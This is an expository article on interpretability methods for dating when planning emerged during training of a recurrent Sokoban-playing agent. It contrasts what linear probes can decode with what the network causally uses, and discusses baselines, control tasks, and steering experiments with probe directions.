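# Dating when planning emerged in training: what a probe can read versus what the network uses

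## The question and the Sokoban agent

Some neural networks learn to plan even though nobody built a planner into them. Training rewards them for good moves, and by the end they choose each move partly based on moves further ahead. To learn when this ability appeared, researchers save copies of the network's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They then test the checkpoints and look for the earliest one at which the network plans. One of the most closely studied cases is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes.

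A researcher runs a half-trained checkpoint of the agent for a thousand episodes and records its activations, the numbers the network computes on the way from the board to a move. The researcher then trains a linear probe, a linear classifier that uses these activations to predict in which direction the agent will next push a box off a given square. The probe predicts well on new levels, so the activations contain information about pushes the agent will make many moves later. But the probe is not part of the agent, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the agent uses that information to choose its moves. The activations and the later pushes would correlate even if it didn't, because both depend on the layout of walls, boxes and targets. A date for planning based on the probe may therefore be too early, by an unknown amount.

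### The game

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of Sokoban played on an eight-by-eight grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. If it moves into a box, it pushes the box one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case neither moves. The agent cannot pull boxes. It earns 10 points for getting all four boxes onto targets and 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 point for each box it pushes off a target and 0.01 points at every step. An unsolved episode ends after 115 to 120 steps.

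Because the agent cannot pull boxes, some mistakes are irreversible. A box in a corner stays there, since the agent would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. If the corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved, though the episode may continue for another hundred steps. A push can also earn a point immediately but make the level unsolvable, when a box on the nearest target blocks the way to the others. An agent that goes after the nearest reward makes such mistakes. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm solves it quickly. A generator produces so many levels (900,000 for training) that a memorised list of moves is of little use on new ones.

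Sokoban is therefore a good place to look for planning, but playing it well does not prove that an agent plans, because a rule of thumb such as "keep boxes out of corners" avoids many of the same traps.

### The agent

Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the agent's design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). An LSTM is a recurrent network that carries a memory, called its cell state, from one step to the next and updates it through learned gates. A ConvLSTM arranges that memory as a grid and computes the new values at each position from that position and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere.

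Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent with three layers. Each layer has a cell state laid out like the board, with 32 channels, so every square has 32 numbers in each layer. Before each move, the agent runs through all three layers three times, making nine successive updates. Each pass is called a tick. The kernels, the small blocks of weights that do the updating, cover only three by three squares, so most information spreads across the board step by step, although a pooling connection also carries a summary of the whole board to every square. The state at the end of one move is the starting state for the next, so a half-finished plan could carry over.

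The last part of the network, the readout, turns the top layer's output and the encoded board into a score for each possible move and an estimate of future reward. The probes read the cell state directly, but information in the cell state has to pass through the network's gates before it can reach the readout and affect a move.

The DRC agent learned from reward alone, over 250 million transitions (single steps of experience in the game), and then solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen. It had no built-in world model, a component that computes which board follows from each move. A system such as MuZero, by contrast, learns an explicit model of its game and runs a hand-written tree search over it.

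Much of the learning happens early. In the original experiments by Guez and colleagues, a DRC of the same shape solved 80% of test levels after 20 million steps, compared with 25% for an ordinary convolutional network. Bush and colleagues therefore had good reason to examine the start of training closely, and they saved a checkpoint every million transitions over the first 50 million.

### Three conditions for planning

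Guez and colleagues declined to define planning by what happens inside an agent. They called their approach behaviourist and asked whether the agent copes with new layouts, learns from little data and plays better when it has more time to think. It did all of these. The trouble is that a sufficiently rich set of learned heuristics might do them too, and Bush and colleagues therefore went back to the inside. They take a plan to be a sequence of possible future actions, and on their account an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

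1. it forms plans;
2. it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
3. these plans influence it when it acts.

The definition is close to the usual one in reinforcement learning, except that it doesn't require an explicit world model. The agent must still predict consequences, but it can use any method.

Of the items in this list, probe accuracy bears only on the formation of plans. If a probe can read a connected route from a box to a target out of the cell state, the cell state contains something like a plan. This doesn't show whether the agent weighed that route against another or acts on it.

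To test whether a representation influences behaviour, a researcher has to intervene on the network. Steering adds a chosen direction, often one that a probe has learned, to the activations while the network runs. Activation patching replaces activations from one input with those from another, and ablation removes or neutralises a component. In each case, the researcher checks whether behaviour changes as it should if the network were using the supposed plan.

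Evaluation is the hardest condition to measure. As evidence for it, Bush and colleagues observed the probe decoding a short route that turns out to be blocked and, a little later, a longer route that works. They also held the agent still for the first five steps of an episode, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and found that the decoded plan increasingly matched its later behaviour over those ticks. Researchers can compute this improvement at every checkpoint, so it is a usable marker. But it is indirect, because a plan that merely grew longer, with no comparison of alternatives, would also match more of what the agent does. The number of extra levels the agent solves after such a pause is even less direct evidence, because it shows only that extra computation helps, whatever that computation consists of.

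Work on independently trained copies of the agent has not fully settled the matter. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish a causally represented plan from search. A simple model can read such a plan, and editing the plan changes the agent's behaviour. Search requires several candidate plans, a value for each and a choice of the best. They found a causally represented plan, but reported a negative result for search, with low confidence, because they could find no representation of each plan's value.

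A later analysis of the weights, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), gives more support to evaluation. It identifies channels that directly represent the intended pushes. Obstacles produce negative values in these channels, and the same weights that extend a path square by square carry the negative values back along it and erase it. Where two directions compete for one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. This seems enough to meet the condition as Bush and colleagues word it, because the network rejects routes based on where they lead, even though it doesn't search by scoring complete plans.

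### Decodable and used

A marker is a quantity that a researcher measures at each checkpoint and takes as a sign of planning. Its onset is the first checkpoint at which it passes a stated threshold and stays past it. Information is decodable if a probe predicts it from the activations better than stated baselines do. The network makes causal use of information if changing that information changes the network's behaviour in the expected way.

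A network of two lines is enough to separate decodability from causal use. It has inputs *u* and *v*, hidden units *h*₁ and *h*₂, and output *y*:

*h*₁ = *u*, *h*₂ = *v*
*y* = 1 · *h*₁ + 0 · *h*₂

A probe on the hidden units recovers *v* without error. But *v* has zero weight in the output, so changing *h*₂ does not change *y*. If *u* and *v* agree on most inputs, as two features of the same board may, a probe that reads only *h*₂ will also predict the network's output, and it will look as if the probe has found a plan. Suppose further training raises that weight from zero to 0.5. Adding *d* to *h*₂ now shifts *y* by 0.5*d*. The network has begun to use *v*, but the probe's accuracy for *v* is perfect both before and after the change.

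Trained networks do the same. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of the encoders with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when tense had varied in training and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When the encoder started from random vectors instead, both figures fell to about 63%. This is a second warning for anyone dating an ability, because part of what a probe reads may have been there before training on the task began. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, mentions another source of unused information, the leftovers of earlier processing that no later computation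 uses.

A probe can also read a variable along a direction the network doesn't use, even when the network does use the variable. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted probes for people's birth years to the language model Llama-2-7B. They then tested each probe's direction by replacing one person's value along it with another person's in the model's activations. With the probe that had the lowest prediction error, the model's answers were as far from the substituted birth decade (a mean squared error of 13.7) as with no intervention. With a probe that predicted less well, the error fell to 7.1.

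The reason lies in how least squares sets its weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + *λ*/*n*),

where *n* is the number of examples and *λ* the strength of a penalty on large weights. With *λ* at zero, a direction along which the activations hardly vary can receive an enormous weight for a trace of chance correlation. These probes predict a number, while the Sokoban probes of Bush and colleagues sort squares into classes and already include a mild penalty, so the result does not transfer directly. It does mean that a failed attempt at steering is weak evidence of non-use. The network may rely on the variable along a direction that the probe missed.

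Decodability doesn't always come before causal use, either. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts objects. In its middle layers, patching the activations at an object's position flipped the predicted count, although probes recovered the count there only weakly. In the last layers, probes on the same positions exceeded 90% accuracy, but patching had no effect. This result compares layers of one trained network, so it is not direct evidence about the order of events in training. Still, it means we can't assume that a probe will only err by dating planning too early.

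In the Sokoban agent, there is a large gap between what a probe can read and what the network uses. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one probe to predict which way boxes will move and another to predict which way the agent will move. On F1, a score that combines precision and recall, the box probe reached 86.4 out of 100 and the agent probe 72.3. When the researchers edited the activations along each probe's directions, the agent's action changed as intended in 49.3% of cases with the box probe and 7.1% with the agent probe, about a sevenfold difference. The likely reason, according to the 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, is that the probes put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan as well as on the channels that hold it.

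*Amnesic Probing* (2020) had earlier proposed testing whether a language model uses a property by removing that property from the model's representation and measuring how much worse the model does on its main task.

### Why the date matters

The date when planning emerged bears on how training, which improves a network in small steps, can produce planning. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) discusses this problem for mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that themselves run an optimisation, such as a search over plans. It argues that gradient descent will find such a network only if a path of roughly steady improvement leads to it, and that a significant part of the algorithm may have to be in place before it brings any gain. In that case, planning would tend to appear late and all at once, if it appears at all.

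By contrast, the essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that networks accumulate heuristics containing fragments of search, and that these fragments improve without any cut-off point at which planning begins. But its argument is about transformers and convolutional networks, which cannot easily repeat one procedure many times. The DRC agent is recurrent, and according to the essay, more recurrence would require rethinking the argument.

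The agent's known mechanism makes it plausible that planning developed gradually. Weights that extend a path one square at a time could help even if they manage only two or three squares, since some boxes start close to a target, but pruning has no value until there are paths to prune. If planning grew this way, short plans should influence behaviour at early checkpoints, and signs of evaluation should appear later. If it developed all at once, influence and evaluation should begin at about the same time. Bush and colleagues found that probe scores and the benefit from extra thinking time rise together early in training, which is consistent with both possibilities. Distinguishing them requires measuring influence at those checkpoints too. An early rise in probe scores cannot replace that measurement. A plan with zero weight in the output cannot affect reward, so its presence is no evidence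 that training was already building on it.

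## Probe accuracy across checkpoints

The probe scores that rise early in the Sokoban agent's training measure how well a linear probe predicts where the agent will walk and which way it will push the boxes.

### Two labels for every square

The probes make a separate prediction for each of the 64 squares. Bush and colleagues defined two properties of a square, which they call concepts. *Agent approach direction* is the direction the agent moves when it next steps onto the square. *Box push direction* is the direction the agent next pushes a box off the square. Both take one of five values: UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT, or NEVER if the event does not happen again before the episode ends.

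These labels depend on moves the agent has yet to make, so the researchers record the whole episode before assigning them. Suppose the agent pushes a box right from square A to square B at step 12, and right again at step 13. If no other box crosses these squares, both have the box label RIGHT on every board up to step 12. A's label changes to NEVER once the box leaves A, and B's label does the same one step later. At each step, the labels show the rest of the route, so a map of them looks like a plan.

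The choice of concept affects the score. The agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto it, so one concept concerns arrivals and the other departures. When the researchers reversed the pair (the direction in which the agent leaves a square, and the direction in which a box arrives), single-square probes did moderately worse for the agent and slightly worse for the boxes. The researchers also tried a more obvious idea, using probes with 10,240 weights to predict the agent's action one to ten steps later from a layer's entire cell state. These probes beat probes on the raw board by only a small margin. It is easy to read from the cell state where things will happen, but not in what order. This failure is useful evidence that linear probes cannot predict everything about the agent's future.

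The standard probe is very small. For a given square it receives only the 32 activations *g* at that position in one layer, taken after the last tick of the move. Each class *k* has its own vector of 32 weights, and the probe computes

*l*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*

and predicts the class with the largest value. Five classes with 32 weights each make 160 weights, and the probe uses the same ones at every square. This is the 1x1 probe; a 3x3 version also takes in the eight surrounding positions and has 1,440 weights. To probe the fully trained agent, Bush and colleagues ran it for 3,000 episodes, which gave 106,600 transitions, and tested on 25,700 more from levels in a separate set. Every transition supplies 64 labelled squares, so the 160 weights are fitted to nearly seven million examples and have little room to overfit.

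### Scoring the probe

The agent never returns to most squares. The published figures imply that about four squares in five have the label NEVER for agent approach direction, so a probe that always answered NEVER would be right about 80% of the time. Macro F1 guards against this. For each class, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of squares with that label that the probe finds. F1 combines them:

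F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the third layer, the probe for agent approach direction has a precision of 0.824 and a recall of 0.856 on the UP class, which gives an F1 of 0.84. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five classes.

| Class | Cell state, layer 3, one square | Raw board, one square | Raw board, 3x3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEVER | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
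| UP | 0.84 | 0 | 0.33 |
| DOWN | 0.83 | 0 | 0.35 |
| LEFT | 0.80 | 0 | 0.35 |
| RIGHT | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| **Macro F1** | **0.85** | **0.23** | **0.46** |

A probe that always predicted NEVER would score about 0.18, because four of its five F1 values would be zero. The single-square baseline scores only slightly higher, at 0.23, because its only input is a code for which of seven things the square contains, such as a wall, empty floor or a box. It therefore has to make the same prediction for every empty square. A score of 0.85 is far above this baseline, but the baseline is easy to beat.

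Because macro F1 weights every class equally, the four directions make up four fifths of the score but only about a fifth of the squares. When the agent rarely pushes a box upwards at a checkpoint, the F1 for UP depends on a few squares, so the macro F1 can jump from one checkpoint to the next even if the network has changed little.

### Refitting at every checkpoint

Bush and colleagues could not fit one set of probes and apply it throughout training. The labels describe what the agent does, and a half-trained agent does different things from a finished one. They therefore ran each checkpoint on its own episodes and trained new probes on the results. (The network may also move the same information to another direction in its activations, which a probe frozen at one checkpoint would miss.)

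With this design, the activations, the labels and the boards the agent reaches all change from one checkpoint to the next. Only a change in the activations is evidence that the network represents more of its future. The labels can become easier to predict without one. Early in training, an agent may push a box into a corner and then wander for a hundred steps, and hardly anything on the board indicates which squares it will cross. If it samples its moves from a nearly even distribution, its route is not yet settled. As the agent solves more levels, the wandering disappears from the data and the remaining moves follow more regular paths. The macro F1 could therefore rise even if the network encoded the board as before.

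One remedy is to fit the raw-board baseline to the same labels at every checkpoint. If the probe's accuracy and the baseline's accuracy rise together, the agent has become more predictable. A widening gap between them is better evidence of a change inside the network, though a linear baseline will miss any pattern that takes several steps of computation to find. A separate network trained to predict the labels from the whole board would be a stricter baseline.

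The amount of probe training data also changes across checkpoints. Bush and colleagues used 1,000 training episodes for each checkpoint, compared with 3,000 for the finished agent. The finished agent's training episodes lasted about 36 steps on average, while an agent that solves nothing uses all 115 to 120. A thousand episodes from a very poor agent therefore yield more transitions than the finished agent's 3,000, but as the agent improves, the number falls to about a third of the finished agent's total. This should matter little to a probe with 160 weights, and if anything it would lower later scores. Scores after 50 million transitions are somewhat lower than for the fully trained agent, which the researchers take as a sign that the representations keep improving slightly. The difference in the amount of probe training data may also contribute to this gap.

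In chess, researchers could avoid most of these problems. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) established the practice of probing a game-playing network throughout training. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, combines a neural network with a tree search and learns by playing against itself. The researchers computed properties such as material and king safety for up to 100,000 positions from human games, then fitted linear probes for these properties in each of the network's 20 blocks at many points over a million training steps. The resulting "what-when-where plots" show how well a probe recovers a concept at different depths in the network and stages of training. Each concept depends only on the board, and the positions stay the same, so any change in the score must come from the network's activations. Many concepts became decodable at about the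 same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing fast. However, McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

A Sokoban experiment could copy this design by replaying one set of recorded episodes through every checkpoint. The labels would then stay fixed, but they would describe what the recorded agent went on to do. If a half-trained agent had a different plan, probe accuracy would be low even though the agent was planning.

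### Reasons a future move can be decodable

Even with stable labels, a high score could have several explanations that involve no planning. One is that the board already implies the move. A box in a narrow corridor can only travel along it, so if there is a target at the end, the box will probably go there. More generally, Sokoban has no chance events, so if the agent always takes its highest-scoring move, the board and the agent's current memory determine everything that follows. As McGrath and colleagues point out, no layer can add information that its input lacked. It can only put existing information in a form that a simple probe can extract.

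Baseline probes on wider patches of the raw board test how much of the score comes from the surrounding squares. Widening the patch from one square to nine raises the baseline score for agent approach direction from 0.23 to 0.46, but raises the cell-state score only from 0.85 to 0.90, so the gap shrinks from 0.62 to 0.43. For box push direction, the gap shrinks from 0.62 to 0.42. Bush and colleagues also tried patches of five by five and seven by seven squares, and again the baselines gained much more than the cell-state probes. They conclude that the agent stores the information about a square at that square's own position, and the figures support this. The comparison is a weaker test for planning, because nine updates per move and the pooling connection already bring information from all over the board to each position, so a patch of the raw board contains less information than a cell-state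 patch of the same size. A linear probe on the raw board also cannot work out whether a path is free, however wide the patch. A higher score from the cell state therefore means that the network has computed something useful about the board, which could be a plan or a good heuristic.

A reactive agent might always go to the nearest box and push it towards the nearest target, without considering what happens afterwards. Its pushes would still form connected lines from boxes to targets. To follow this rule, the agent has to encode where the nearest target lies, and a probe could use that encoding to predict many pushes in advance, even though the agent doesn't plan. An untrained network offers a partial check. The researcher runs the trained agent's episodes through the same architecture with random weights and fits probes to the same labels. Random weights already mix neighbouring squares in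 complicated ways, which gives the probe more to work with than the raw board does. If the probe still scores well, the agent's behaviour is simple enough to predict from almost any encoding, and training need not have produced a representation of the future. A low score is less informative, because a network trained to follow the reactive rule would also have better features than a random one. Probing such a network would be the more direct comparison.

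Information about the future may also be decodable because the network needs it for its present output. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate two accounts of why a language model's activations predict words it has not yet written. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes something now that is useful only later. Under *breadcrumbs*, the features that best predict the next word happen to help with later words too. The difference shows up in training. If each position *i* in the text had its own copy of the weights, *θ*ᵢ, and its own loss, ℓᵢ, the gradient would be

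Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇*θ*ᵢ ℓⱼ, with *j* ≥ *i*

The terms with *j* greater than *i* train the model to do computation at one position that reduces the loss at a later one. Wu and colleagues removed these terms, a procedure they call myopic training, and measured how much worse the model became.

Ordinary and myopic training gave very different results on an artificial task. At each position, a small transformer had to output either the current number *x* or the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. The efficient solution is to compute sin(10*x*) as soon as *x* arrives, even though the current position doesn't need it. When the sum was required 30% of the time, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.003 and myopic training 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes found sin(10*x*) in the activations of the ordinary model. On natural text, small models such as GPT-2 performed almost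 as well with myopic training, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. In the larger Pythia 2.8B, pre-caching was no longer negligible.

Later work does not settle the balance between pre-caching and breadcrumbs. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) fitted linear maps from the activations of the language model Gemma 2 to words up to five positions ahead. The maps relied less on pre-cached features than on features that serve the immediate prediction, which again suggests breadcrumbs. But *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the balance depends on the task. The computation before an output carried information mainly about the next few symbols in models trained on a formal grammar, but it also carried a good deal about later steps in models trained to find paths, a task more like Sokoban.

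The Sokoban agent could learn pre-caching, since its training passes error signals back through 20 steps at a time. But information about future pushes is also useful at the current step for something other than choosing moves. Training penalises errors in the readout's estimate of future reward, and knowing which boxes will reach their targets improves that estimate. The agent could therefore learn to represent future pushes only to estimate reward, and a probe could not distinguish this from a plan used to choose moves.

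*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tests whether probes on language models detect the final answer or only what the model is about to write. The models reason in writing about puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before a model names a wrong candidate, the researchers fit the same kind of probe to two targets, the upcoming candidate and the final answer. With Qwen3.5-4B, the probe recovered the upcoming candidate 96.6% of the time and the final answer 22.1%, where guessing would give 18.6%. An answer probe that succeeds just before the model writes its answer may therefore be detecting the next word rather than a decision. In another experiment, with a different model, task and probe, the final answer was easier to recover than the next mention, and the researchers could not determine which difference was responsible. In Sokoban, the equivalent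 control is to sort squares by how far ahead their labelled event lies. The label of the square that the agent enters next is its current move, so a score computed only on squares that the agent reaches ten or more steps later would exclude current moves.

### When the probe does the work

A probe is a trained model, so it can learn to solve the task instead of reading the solution from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by also training probes on a control task. Their main example is predicting parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary is assigned a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the words and memorising their labels. They define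 *selectivity* as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one could memorise much more of the control task. Comparing representations by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), probably because the identity of the word is easier to read there. Checkpoints could differ in the same way, so a rise in raw accuracy during training may partly reflect some simple cue becoming easier to read.

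Minimum description length can also expose memorisation. It measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) cites a case in which accuracy on the real and control tasks was close, at 97.5% and 91.9%, but the description lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits.

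The Sokoban probes, with 160 weights, are much less able to memorise than a probe with a hidden layer. Location is a more plausible shortcut than memorisation. The pooling connection has separate weights for every position, so the activations may encode each square's location, and agents probably visit some parts of the board more than others. A control task for Sokoban could assign each grid position a fixed random direction and test whether the probe learns it.

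*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with the same problem in language models. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will enable the model to answer directly. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which removes every link between state and label except position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Shuffling Sokoban labels between boards, one position at a time, would serve the same purpose. Researchers have applied selectivity to game-playing networks before, for instance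 to an AlphaZero agent for the board game Hex in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022).

Even a selective probe can read information that the network has no use for. The sentence encoders, for example, retained the tense of verbs without needing it. Ravichander and colleagues then ran a cleaner test. They trained networks to judge whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter, and inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. Its presence was irrelevant to the task and could not have come from pretrained word vectors, yet a probe detected it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information while doing the task equally well, so spare capacity seems to partly explain why it is retained. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one. If a suitable and sensitive probe finds no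 trace of future pushes at a checkpoint, the agent is therefore unlikely to be planning in those terms yet.

### Routes the agent rejects

Even if the probe passes all these controls and does read the agent's future route from a representation that training produced, the agent might have considered only one route. A route that the agent considered and dropped would be the clearest sign that it evaluates its plans.

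Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tried to decode the unchosen path from the language model Gemma-4-31B. The model read a description of two branching paths with rewards at their ends and answered A or B. A probe applied just before the answer had to identify, from six candidates, the second state on the path the model did not choose. The descriptions came in pairs, and the probe had to be right on both. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, no better than guessing. A baseline that used only simple features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%.

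A follow-up showed that a study with better results could still be misleading. If a probe can identify the state on the chosen path, it may find the other one by elimination, even if the network never represented it. Sion therefore built matched worlds in which only the continuation of the unchosen path changed, while the choice and the representations of the candidates stayed identical. A decoder that relies on the choice or the candidates alone cannot exceed 50% there. The probe scored 52.1%, which is within the range of chance. Sion does not infer that the model ignored the alternative, since the probe may have been too weak to find it. According to Sion's summary, *Internal Planning in Language Models* did find information about correct continuations that the model never used.

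The Sokoban score also counts traces of a rejected route as errors. The labels come from the agent's actual moves, so every square that lies only on an abandoned route is labelled NEVER. If the agent first represents a short, blocked route and then replaces it with a longer one, a probe that correctly reads the short route is scored as wrong. A checkpoint that compares routes could therefore score lower, for a few ticks, than one that keeps its first route. Detecting rejected routes requires labels from another source, such as pairs of levels with two known routes that differ only in whether a wall blocks the route the agent does not take. If the decoded map changed along that unused route while the agent's moves stayed the same, the probe would be reading an alternative and not just a forecast of the agent's behaviour.

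## Steering the Sokoban agent with probe directions

Trained probes also provide a way to test whether the agent uses the information they read. Bush and colleagues took the class vectors *w*ₖ of their single-square probes and added them to the agent's cell state while it played. At a square with activations *g*, the edit is

*g*′ = *g* + *α* *w*ₖ

where *α* sets the strength. The probe's score for class *k* becomes

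*w*ₖ · *g*′ = *w*ₖ · *g* + *α* |*w*ₖ|²

so it always rises. This is simple arithmetic and tells us nothing about the agent. The test is whether the agent then behaves as if it had formed the inserted plan itself.

### Making the agent take the long way

In an Agent-Shortcut level, all the boxes and targets lie in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short path or a long one. Left alone, it takes the short path. Suppose the long path begins on the square below the agent. The researchers then do the following:

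1. They pick one layer and add the NEVER vector at every square of the short path. They repeat this at every step of the episode.
2. They add the DOWN vector at the first square of the long path, and repeat this until the agent steps onto that square.
3. They leave every move to the agent, and count a success if it solves the level by the long path.

Box-Shortcut levels apply the same idea to boxes. Three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. The researchers add the box probe's NEVER vector along the short route. They also add the probe's vector for the direction of the long route's first push to the box's starting square.

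Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each by rotation and reflection, which gives 200. They ran every test with *α* = 1 and five independently trained probes. As a control, they used vectors from five randomly initialised probes, scaled to about the same length. The success rates, in per cent with standard deviations, were:

| Levels and vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
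|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, trained probes | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 0.0 |
| Agent-Shortcut, random probes | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 |
| Box-Shortcut, trained probes | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 80.6 ± 2.4 |
| Box-Shortcut, random probes | 31.5 ± 13.9 | 30.9 ± 25.8 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained vectors do much better than random ones on average, and the agent still plays well enough to finish the level. The edit marks only the first square of the long path, so the agent has to work out the rest. In the published examples, the plan that the probe decodes after four steps also follows the long path. The squares that were not edited give better evidence that the edit changed the plan and did not simply force a move, because the decoded plan there comes from the network's own computation. At the edited squares, the edit itself raises the score that the probe reads.

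When Bush and colleagues left out the NEVER vectors and added only the direction, the interventions worked less often, and the drop was much larger for the agent's paths than for the box routes. They suggest that the agent plans its own paths largely by avoiding squares marked NEVER, and relies less on avoidance when it plans pushes.

### What random directions can do

The random vectors succeed in about 30% of Agent-Shortcut levels on average, but their success rates vary widely. In layer 3, the five rates have a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one set of random vectors, though not trained to represent anything, must have sent the agent the long way in about 70% or more of the levels.

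The design of the levels probably explains this. There are only two ways to reach the boxes, and the edit disturbs every square of one of them. If the disturbance makes the short path unattractive for any reason, a competent agent will take the longer one, whether or not the network interprets the inserted vector as "never".

Even an unspecific edit can change which target an agent pursues. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes a maze-playing network that must collect coloured keys in a fixed order. In a test maze where it could reach any key directly, it went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time, and it still navigated well. According to the thesis, the network's activations rise as it collects keys, so the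 offset imitates a later stage of the game. The thesis also warns that such an edit may exploit a mechanism the network does not normally use to choose a target.

The threshold for dating the onset of causal use has to apply to the difference in steering success between trained and random directions at the same checkpoint. If a researcher instead chose the first checkpoint where steering succeeds in half of the Agent-Shortcut levels, a probe direction could pass early even if it had no special role in the network, since a random direction can pass that threshold in the finished agent. Five random probes are also too few for this comparison, because a trained probe that was no better than random would still beat all five in one case out of six. With 19 random probes, this would happen in one case out of 20.

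Steering in layer 3 on Box-Shortcut levels is a better marker. The trained probes succeed there 80.6% of the time and the random ones 4.1%, and both figures vary little. In layer 1, the trained probes score less than two standard deviations above the random average. Adding the probe's vector for a wrong direction at the start of the long path would be another useful control. It disturbs the network about as much as the right vector does, so any difference in success would have to come from what the vector represents.

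### How hard to push

Bush and colleagues also varied *α* and found that steering fails when it is too small or too large. If *α* is too small, the edit barely changes what the network represents, and the agent behaves as before. If it is too large, the edit pushes the activations far outside their range in training, and the later layers no longer process them sensibly. Applying the edit to two or three squares of the long path instead of one helps when *α* is small and hurts when it is large.

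No single value of *α* works for every network. An agent with nine layers and one tick per move needed *α* = 4, as did a network without recurrence. The best value may therefore also change during training, partly because the size of a probe's weights depends on the size of the activations. Suppose all the activations in a layer double between two checkpoints and nothing else changes. A refitted probe can reach the same scores with weights half as large. At *α* = 1, the researcher then adds a vector half as long to activations twice as large, so the edit is a quarter as strong relative to the activations. The steering success rate could fall even though the network uses the information just as before.

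A researcher could search for the best *α* at each checkpoint, but would need to run the same search for the random directions, because choosing the best of several strengths raises the score of any direction. Choosing *α* on one set of levels and measuring success on another would also be safer.

### Replacing thinking steps

In the Shortcut levels, a successful edit makes the agent play worse than it would without steering, but Bush and colleagues also designed levels where steering should make it play better. In a Cutoff level, a box stands next to a target at the entrance of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns an immediate point, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. To solve the level, the agent must push that box out of the way.

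Without intervention, the trained agent solves none of the 200 Cutoff levels. When it is forced to stay still for enough steps at the start, called thinking steps, it solves the vast majority. The researchers tried to replace these steps with an edit. In one version, they marked the corridor entrance with the direction the agent would take to enter it, as if the agent had already planned its way back from the far box. In another, they marked the first box with the direction that pushes it aside. A third version combined the two. They repeated the edits at every tick until the agent moved the box.

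With no thinking steps, some of these edits made the agent solve levels that it otherwise always fails. The inserted vectors can therefore have the same effect on behaviour as extra computation. This fits the idea that the agent uses thinking steps to extend its plan until the plan reaches the corridor entrance. It also answers the possible objection that steering in the Shortcut levels merely spoils the agent's preferred route.

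The results also varied by layer, in ways the probe scores do not predict. The probe decodes box directions best in layer 2, with a macro F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.87 in each of the other layers. Yet in the Cutoff levels, adding box directions in layer 2 worked no better than adding random vectors. Adding agent directions in that layer was highly successful, while in layer 3 box directions worked much better than agent directions. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. It could then detect there that pushing the box into the entrance conflicts with its plan to walk through. This explanation is a conjecture, since they did not isolate the computation.

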